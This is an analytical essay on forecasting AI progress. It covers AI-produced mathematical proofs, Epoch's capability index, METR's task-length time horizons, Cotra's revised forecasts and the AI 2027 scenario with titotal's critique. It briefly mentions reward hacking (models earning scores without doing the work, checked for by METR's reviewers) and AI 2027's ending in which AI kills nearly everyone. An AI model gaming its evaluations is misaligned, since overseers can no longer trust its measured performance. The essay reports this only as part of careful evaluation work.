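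Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to the journalist Kai Williams in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed within a day that the proof is correct. They compared the theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, to make sure that it wasn't something weaker. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several checking programs, written by different authors in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these programs have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof, given the usual axioms of set theory.

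In September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. As Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* explains, this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, each worth a million dollars. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger version of the result on the same day as the Riemann proof.

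Two famous results may not be typical. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This matters because a single counterexample refutes a general claim, and a computer may find one by trying enormous numbers of candidates, with little insight. The count suggests that most of the AI results are not of this kind. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found almost the same share in a separate collection of 372 results from one model,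 which OpenAI had released on 6 October. Of these, 78 (21%) were counterexamples.

### One kind of model, many kinds of test

Forecasters reply to the first-step objection that these successes are not separate in the way that chess and Go were. Almost all of OpenAI's 372 results came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt, according to the company's account in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The results cover most broad areas of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his own favourite techniques in two of the solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". Deep Blue could not carry a technique from one area to another in this way.

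Benchmark scores also rise together in many subjects outside mathematics, from programming to general knowledge. The research institute Epoch AI uses this pattern to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score.

The index rests on a simple statistical model. Each AI model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is

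1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. If a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 140, a model with a capability of 150 should score 73% and a model at 160 should score 88%. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 160, they should score 27% and 50%. If the difficulty is only 100, they should score 99.3% and 99.8%, so that test is little use for comparing them. By combining benchmarks, Epoch can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no single test suits both, as long as models in between took some of the same tests as each.

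The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch sets the scale by fixing the scores of two reference models, so a gain of ten points does not mean ten units of intelligence. The procedure would give every model a score even if benchmark results had little to do with one another, but the index is informative because one number per model predicts most of the benchmark scores fairly well.

Psychologists have argued for over a century about what such a pattern means in people. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he inferred a general factor of intelligence. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many independent abilities would produce the same pattern if each test drew on a large random sample of them, so the correlations alone are not enough to decide which account is right.

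Each new generation of AI models gets more computing power, more data and more training in programming, mathematics, law and medicine at the same time. Its scores in these subjects would therefore rise together even if training in one did nothing for the others. To test whether it does help, researchers could train one model further on mathematics alone and see whether its other scores improve.

Whether AI systems have one strong general ability or many separate ones may not matter for a short forecast, because companies will probably keep paying for better scores in every subject they can test. It matters a great deal for tasks they cannot easily test. Progress on benchmarks should carry over to those tasks if there is a strong general ability, but if the abilities are separate, the index could keep rising while performance on those tasks hardly improves.

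### Tasks with checkable answers

The first-step objection has therefore changed, and few critics now say that AI can do only one thing. Critics argue instead that the gains are concentrated in verifiable tasks, whose results people or programs can check easily and reliably, and that success there is weak evidence about work where nobody can be sure what a good answer looks like. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a version of this argument when they describe a widening gap between checkable and open-ended tasks.

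A checker helps a great deal when a model can make many attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. If a program can check the answers, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one confirmed solution. Without a checker, the user would have about three right answers among the 300 and no way to tell which they were. Even a fairly good checker may not be enough, because one that accepts 5% of wrong answers would let through about 15 of them along with the three right ones.

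Programs that check solutions also help in training. Developers have a model attempt many problems, then adjust it to make the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. They can do this cheaply on a huge scale only if a computer can recognise success.

Judgments about research ideas are much harder to check. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, which tests whether AI can tell good research proposals from worse ones, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would average 50%, and would do at least as well as the best model about 4% of the time. In November Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, scored below chance.

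With so few pairs, luck typically moves a score by about five percentage points, so the rerun does not show that models have become worse judges. But an improvement close to the one in mathematics would have been visible, and there was none. A more serious weakness is that the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would have worked. The 77% estimate for humans suggests that experts often disagree with one another.

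The Riemann proof shows the same contrast within one project, because Lean can check a proof but no program can score an explanation in the same way. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Computers can confirm that every step is valid, so mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but they do not yet know why.

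Being able to check an answer does not guarantee success, however. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and mathematicians can combine its fractional solutions to make new ones. For this curve, the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5 generates all the rest, so its rank is 1. Curves of high rank are very hard to find, but anyone who finds enough independent solutions can prove that a curve's rank is at least that high. Epoch AI includes the search for such curves in a collection of unsolved problems that it chose because a program can check any proposed answer.

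Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, published in November 2026, reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32 in about three months. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. A good way of checking results lets a searcher recognise success, but someone still has to supply an idea for where to look. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit, and no number of record-breaking curves can settle the question.

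### Whether AI research is checkable

A forecaster can accept all of this and point out that an intelligence explosion depends on AI research, where much of the work can be checked. Researchers can run code against tests, measure whether a new training method reaches the same score with less computing, and sometimes get a result from a small model within hours. An AI that was very bad at explaining mathematics to people might still be very good at finding better training methods.

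This is a strong reply, and it also reduces the importance of the TASTE result. Suppose exactly one proposal in every pair would work, and a laboratory tests whichever one its judge prefers. To get 100 successes, it needs about 130 experiments if the judge is right 77% of the time, 167 if the judge is right 60% of the time, and 200 if it chooses by coin toss. If experiments are cheap, even a laboratory that chooses by coin toss can match the best of these judges by running about half as many again. If each experiment means training a large model for months, it may not be able to afford the extra ones. Real ideas also fail much more than half the time, which makes a good judge more valuable than in this example.

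Mitchell's warning about shortcuts also applies to automated research, because a change that raises a benchmark score may make the model more capable or only better at that benchmark. A method that works on a small model may also fail on a large one. Researchers can check for both problems, but someone has to think of the checks, and running them takes time and computing power.

The reply therefore makes it plausible that AI will take over most of the working hours in AI research, but the remaining judgements could still be a bottleneck.

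### Four questions about a run of successes

None of this makes induction from successes unreasonable. People generalise from samples all the time, and the usual precautions apply:

1. How wide is the range of tasks? Success at 300 problems in every branch of mathematics supports a forecast about mathematics, but says little about management.
2. Who selected the tasks, and when? A list that existed before the attempts is best, and *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) uses several, including Hilbert's problems and the Millennium problems. Even then, somebody has to check the entries. Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that 111 problems on a list of Paul Erdős's questions changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of them years before.
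3. Do the successes have a shared cause? If one model produced them all, a better model will probably produce more. If each needed its own machine, as with Deep Blue, the next task may need another.
4. Did anyone count the failures? Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls AI's mathematical results an "existence proof", meaning that they show what AI can do. To know how often it can do it, one also needs the attempts that came to nothing.

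Companies most often leave the last question unanswered. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances around the start of August 2026, at less than $2,000 each, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not revealed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. OpenAI disclosed more in October. Leech and colleagues report that the 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%. Since 63% of the results are full solutions, the model completely solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

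Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how the academic researcher Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tested AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, on 67 math problems. The system improved slightly on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight.

| Case | Range of tasks | Selection | Shared cause | Failures counted |
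| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Chess | IBM built it for the task | None beyond chess | Yes, it played in public |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67 problems in several areas of mathematics | Researchers chose them | One system | Yes, 8 of 67 |
| OpenAI's ten advances, August 2026 | Mathematics and theoretical computer science | OpenAI chose them | One model | No |
| OpenAI's 372 results, October 2026 | Most broad areas of mathematics | OpenAI chose about 4,000 | One model, mostly one prompt | Yes, about 3,600 |
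| djbinder's count, December 2026 | The 100 most-discussed open problems | Number of mentions in papers | Similar models from several companies, often with human help | Partly: 68 remain open, but nobody knows how many attempts failed |

Counting successes can also mislead because it treats them all as equal. *How much has discovery accelerated?* found that the discovery of software flaws had sped up in 2026, but less for the more severe ones. It also found that the number of flaws attackers exploit had grown much more slowly than the number of known flaws. The mathematical evidence is stronger on this point because djbinder's list consists of problems that mathematicians kept writing about.

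The results of 2026 are thus a good reason to expect AI to prove many more hard theorems. To extend the forecast to AI research, one would want the same kind of record for that field, with a list of questions fixed in advance, including some that require judgement, and an account of every failed attempt.

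## METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasters come closest to having such a record in software. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gives AI models a fixed set of tasks and counts their successes and failures. It summarizes each model's results as a time horizon, the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people need to do it, so a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time at tasks that take them two hours.

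METR's chart of these horizons against model release dates is one of the most widely shared in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal. People often post it to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. The scenario *AI 2027* used the same measure to forecast an intelligence explosion.

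### From human hours to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, the easiest of which take a programmer a few seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes two of the hardest tasks in a later version of the set. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes people about eight hours, and fixing the control software of a robot whose wheels slip takes about 30 hours.

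METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience do each task as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable timings, METR mostly relies on expert estimates.
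2. Each model attempts every task several times. METR now uses six runs per task, while Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes about eight in the original data. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check for reward hacking, in which a model earns the score without doing the work.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
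4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

For a task of length *t* and a model with a 50% horizon of *h*, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

where *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a convenient example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's original figures for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A curve through those two points has a *k* of about 0.81. It predicts that GPT-5 will succeed at 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones.

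The results are less smooth than the curve. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore does not mean that retrying a failed task will usually work.

It also does not mean that the model works alone for that long, because models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

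### The trend speeds up

METR's first results, announced in March 2025, showed that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Lee, GPT-2, the leading model of 2019, could do tasks that take programmers about two seconds. *How to game the METR plot* gives a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first results. That is almost 11 doublings in six years.

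*Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, removing 15 that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on, and adding 73. The new set had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
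| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The table shows that progress sped up around 2024 on both sets of tasks, and that the choice of tasks affects how fast it seems to be. The revision cut the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the line between them. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The long-run figure is the same in both columns partly because METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest models instead of testing them again.

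The estimates for individual models have wide error ranges, especially at the top:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Error range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
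| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The last row is not exactly comparable with the others, because METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it also said that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

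*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set of tasks includes much longer ones and some that call for judgement. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites the news site The Information in reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 1.7 doublings above the estimate for Opus 4.6, or about six months' growth at that rate, so the new figure fits the recent trend.

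### When the horizon reaches a month

If a model has a horizon of 16 hours, the most that the January tasks could reliably measure, it would need 3.4 doublings to reach a working month, which is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long. That would take about 24 months if each doubling took seven months, or about 12 months if each took 3.6.

Many employers would not hand over a month of work to a system that fails half the time, so a forecaster might use the 80% horizon instead. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, a gap of about 2.5 doublings. METR finds that the two horizons grow at very similar rates, so switching to the 80% horizon should delay each forecast date by roughly the same amount.

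| Milestone, starting from a 50% horizon of 16 hours | Doublings | At 7 months each | At 3.6 months each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One working month, 50% success | 3.4 | 24 months | 12 months |
| One working month, 80% success | 5.8 | 41 months | 21 months |
| One working year, 50% success | 7.0 | 49 months | 25 months |
| One working year, 80% success | 9.4 | 66 months | 34 months |

If the trend continues, requiring higher reliability therefore matters less than it might seem, because a limited number of doublings would make up for even a very large constant factor. But some jobs need far more than 80% reliability. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending the GPT-5 curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute, so a two-hour horizon is a poor guide to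 performance on work that must almost never go wrong.

The extrapolation also depends on its starting point. The error range for Opus 4.6 covers 3.6 doublings, so measurement error alone makes the model's position on the trend uncertain by about 13 months at the faster rate. That is longer than it would take, at the same rate, to get from 16-hour tasks to month-long ones.

A METR researcher wrote in the online discussion *METR measuring AI ability to complete long tasks* that the original data put one-month tasks in 2027 if the faster recent growth continued, and in 2029 or 2030 otherwise. Starting from tasks that take a working week in November 2026, the faster rate now gives the summer of 2027 and the slower one early 2028. The original estimate of 2029 or 2030 already looks too late.

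### Cotra's correction

Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed growth rate, as the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, soon found. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model then, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra suspected that growth had sped up, so she raised her central guess to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

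Opus 4.6, with its estimated horizon of 12 hours, came out about three weeks later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on 5 March, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

The 12-hour figure was weak evidence by itself, since the bottom of its range was no higher than the estimate for Opus 4.5. Cotra did not take it literally and gave more weight to how AI performed on long tasks. Of 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine to run), which would each take a person weeks or months.

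Her new guess is close to what the faster trend gives. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it doubles about 4.5 times in the thirteen months from November 2025, growing from five hours to about 110. With the November update's doubling time of 3.6 months, it doubles 3.6 times and reaches about 60 hours. The best reported horizon was roughly 40 hours in November, so the January forecast looks too low and the March one may prove too high.

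Cautious extrapolation failed here, because Cotra had allowed for faster growth and still guessed low. Her error also counts against the common assumption that people who extend trends always exaggerate. But a forecaster in January could have defended either growth rate from the same chart, and the two rates gave forecasts for the end of that year that differed by a factor of about six.

Cotra also pointed out that debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, while a month-long software project usually consists of parts that different people can do at once. If AI agents can divide large projects well and keep good records, reliable agents with an 80-hour horizon might manage projects of almost any size. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, so as horizons grow it may run out of tasks it can count as long. Cotra doubted that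 large projects could be fully divided this way, because planning the division can take months and people benefit from knowing the whole project.

### Too few long tasks

*How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 of METR's tasks were between one and four hours long, the range of the leading models' horizons in 2025. The January revision left a similar problem among longer tasks, since METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

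Lee explains that the error range widens when a model gets very good because METR has to locate a horizon between tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot. Once the model solves some of the hardest tasks, few are left to show where its ability ends. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that a single extra task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, which Becker remembered as 14 and a half hours, to something like eight or 20 hours.

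Timing programmers on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays them at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

The trend is much more robust than the estimates of individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

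A consistent error has little effect on the trend because it shifts every point by the same proportion. If METR's times were all twice what they should be, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to its better programmers, which would cause such an error. Ordinary programmers would then need longer for the hard tasks than METR recorded, and the true trend would be steeper.

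### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a program can score. Ordinary work is seldom like this. Lee points out that goals change while people work towards them, and colleagues may disagree about whether a job was done well. METR accepts the point, and found that models did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it. It also advises treating a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee, because someone who already knows the project would be faster.

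METR's main reply is that it found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, although the time horizons differed. If AI's time horizon on real work is only several doublings behind, one can still use the chart to predict progress there, with a delay.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tested this with figures on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. He estimated the models' METR horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's own work and 41 times the horizon in Google's. For the best models of 1 September 2026, the same method gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, while Naam's central estimate for real work at OpenAI was about 12 minutes.

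Some of that gap comes from the conversion. If the ratio for GPT-5 still holds, a 50% horizon of a working week corresponds to about seven hours at 80%, which is far less than 26.7 hours but still about 36 times as long as 12 minutes. Another objection, which Naam lists, is that some real tasks are impossible. If more than a fifth of what employees ask for is impossible, even a perfect model never reaches 80% success, and its measured horizon is zero.

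A constant gap would not change the forecast much, since a factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 18 months at the faster rate. Naam's more important finding is that the gap grew between June and October, when OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly than the extrapolations did. Four months is a short period, and employees may have given better models harder work. If the difference in growth persists, though, METR's chart will become steadily less useful for predicting what AI does inside companies.

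Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives a reason to expect such a difference. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

METR's November update tested some of that work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test is an ordinary part of AI research, so the first result counts against assuming that a model with a week-long horizon can do a researcher's week of work. But only METR's staff judged the designs, and they did so by their own needs, so other laboratories might have found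 some useful.

### Whether hours are an even scale

Some critics argued in 2026 that AI has no good y-axis, meaning no scale on which equal distances represent equal gains in ability. Time horizons don't seem to provide one, even though they are measured in hours. If each extra hour represented the same gain in ability, the improvement from Opus 4.5, at five hours, to Opus 4.6, at twelve, would be larger than all the progress from the first computer to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes.

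The critics suggest that the exponential trend may come from how long tasks take people. A problem slightly beyond someone's ability can take that person ten times as long as one slightly within it. If human time rises exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves by the same modest amount every year will have an exponentially growing horizon. The chart would then be accurate, but steady progress would look explosive because it is measured in hours. The same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index form much straighter lines, but the index's units also depend on assumptions, so the comparison doesn't establish whether progress is steady or exponential.

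Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to measure how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take humans about two to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

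This affects the apparent acceleration, because the leading models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, but it cannot explain all of the acceleration. The estimated horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. That is a doubling every 3.7 months, and both horizons are above 30 minutes, where Fithian found nothing unusual.

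Whether or not hours are a good measure of intelligence, people can use them to make testable forecasts, such as that a model will succeed half the time on month-long software tasks by mid-2027. The y-axis argument does count against treating the curve as a measure of intelligence, which people often do when they cite it as evidence of a coming singularity.

### Why the line is straight

A straight line on a logarithmic chart shows that growth has been exponential, but not why. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) offers part of an explanation. AI agents often seem to have the skill for each step but struggle to put many steps together. A model with a 1% chance of ruining the task at each step would have a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps. With a 0.5% chance of error, it could get through 138 steps equally often. So if the error rate kept halving at a steady pace,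 the horizon would keep doubling at the same pace.

This simple account is incomplete. It predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% one, but GPT-5's was less than a fifth as long. More importantly, it doesn't explain why the error rate should keep halving. That depends on computing power, training methods and the people who improve them, and any of these could change. The trend has already changed, with faster growth since 2024 that nobody could have predicted by extending the earlier trend line.

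METR compared several curves with its data up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It does not use an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown. As with Kurzweil's computing trend, the lack of a slowdown is not evidence that any ceiling is far away.

### What a singularity would still need

The trend gives reason to expect that, within a year or two, AI will be able to complete self-contained software tasks that take people a month, about half the time or more. This would matter a good deal even if progress then stopped. To predict a singularity from this, a forecaster also has to show that the ability extends to the less tidy parts of AI research, including choosing what to try, and that AI's help speeds up the research as a whole. METR examined the second question separately in its study of Anthropic.

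For an explosion, the speed-up then has to compound, with each improvement shortening the wait for the next. Cotra (2026) states this condition in the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". A one-time doubling of research speed might cut the horizon's doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.8, but growth would still be exponential.

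Small differences in how much each doubling time shortens greatly change when the curve reaches infinity. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Growth is then hyperbolic and reaches infinity after 36 months. If each doubling takes 20% less time, growth reaches infinity after 18 months. Yet after three doublings the two cases are only about a month apart, too close for METR's measurements to distinguish. The METR researcher in the 2025 discussion gave this as the reason the original paper made no such forecast. Nobody could say whether growth would speed up by 10% or 20% per doubling without relying heavily on prior beliefs.

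The paper mentions that human-level AI would have an infinite horizon, since no task would be too long for a machine that could do everything people can. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so this is a reasonable argument that the horizon will eventually grow faster than exponentially. But an infinite horizon would mean only that the machine no longer fell behind people on longer tasks, which could be true of a machine no more intelligent than the people METR hired.

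If AI were already greatly accelerating its own development, the doubling time should keep shrinking. In January METR put it at 89 days for models released from 2024 onwards. The figure reported in November was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The tasks changed between the two estimates, so the difference does not show that progress slowed, but the data do not yet show the continued shortening of the doubling time that an explosion requires.

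## AI 2027 and the record of past forecasts

In April 2025 a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, which uses METR's trend in a detailed story about an intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose unreliable AI agents of 2025 develop into superintelligence within about two and a half years. In one ending the company slows down in time, and in the other it keeps racing and AI kills nearly everyone.

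OpenBrain concentrates on AI that helps with AI research. By the end of 2026 its models make research on AI software 1.9 times as fast as it would be without them. In March 2027 it has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The team assumed that this would make research about five times as fast, and that an AI better than the best human researchers would make it about 25 times as fast. At that speed, a year's progress takes about two weeks, so in the story OpenBrain goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence within 2027.

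The team considered 2027 the most likely year for all this, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds, were somewhat later. Many readers nonetheless thought the team expected it by 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by co-author Scott Alexander, puts Kokotajlo's median at 2028 and describes the scenario as faster than roughly 80% of the possibilities.

A detailed story is also less likely to come true than a vague one. If a scenario makes 30 independent predictions and each has a 90% chance of coming true, the chance that all 30 do is about 4%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), another co-author, Eli Lifland, explains that the team accepted this drawback because specific hypotheses are useful even when a particular one is unlikely. It is fairer to judge a detailed scenario by how many of its predictions came true and how late the others are.

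### Doublings that keep getting shorter

The date for the superhuman coder came from *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a supplement from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo runs. One of its two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizons until they are long enough for a superhuman coder, then moves the date earlier because AI would speed up research along the way.

The model could extend the trend in several ways, including one in which every doubling of the horizon takes the same time and another in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The team had some reason to take the second seriously. Horizons had grown faster since 2024. Later doublings might also be easier, because someone who can carry out a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year project.

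If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *r*, then *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*) / *r*

months, and infinitely many take *T* / *r*. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a reduction of 10%, that is 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. The table starts from a horizon of 15 minutes, about the best that METR had measured at 80% success in March 2025.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each takes 10% less than the last |
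| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One working month | 9.4 | 42 | 28 |
| One working year | 13.0 | 58 | 34 |
| Ten working years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| A thousand working years | 22.9 | 103 | 41 |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 |

Forecasters disagree about how long a time horizon an AI needs to be a superhuman coder. The disagreement matters a great deal if every doubling of the horizon takes the same time, because a horizon of a thousand working years then comes five years after a horizon of one working month. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the gap is only 13 months.

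The starting point also hardly matters if each doubling takes less time than the last. If the best AI of March 2025 could manage only tasks that take a person 15 milliseconds, which is too short for any real task, it would reach tasks that take a working year only nine months later than in the table. The delay would be almost six years if every doubling took the same time.

The date depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the measurements. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months instead of 45, and METR's data could not show which rate was right.

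### titotal's critique

A computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025) made this a central objection to the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. After working through the model's code, which is only about 300 lines long, titotal argued that the team had given little justification for the shrinking doublings and had attached no uncertainty to the 10%. titotal accepted rough models in general but objected that a dramatic story had led readers to treat this one as rigorous research.

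titotal also objected that the curve fits the past badly. Run backwards, the rule makes earlier doublings longer, at 5 months, then 5.6, then 6.2. The 10.8 doublings between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet should then have taken about 95 months, but they took 72. The gap is not enormous, and growth could have started to speed up only recently. But in that case the older data are no evidence for the curve.

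The team conceded a good deal, and Lifland accepted that the code handled the shrinking doublings crudely. The team replied to the point about milliseconds that it would have thought rapid shrinkage much less likely if horizons had been that short, so the 10% applied only to growth from the 2025 level. That answers the thought experiment, but it also confirms that the team based the 10% on a judgement about the future rather than on the trend.

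The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the model was worth publishing because it was the least bad one available and because a public model lets other people see where the dates come from and correct them. The team used some of titotal's points in the model's successor. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the scrutiny but thought titotal demanded too close a match with past data.

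titotal was right about the shape of the curve, and the team already had some doubts about the model. It gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030, because he expected it to contain mistakes he had not found. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who had adapted the model before publication, also expected a longer wait. They cited bottlenecks in research, the companies' commercial incentives and government intervention.

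### The revised model

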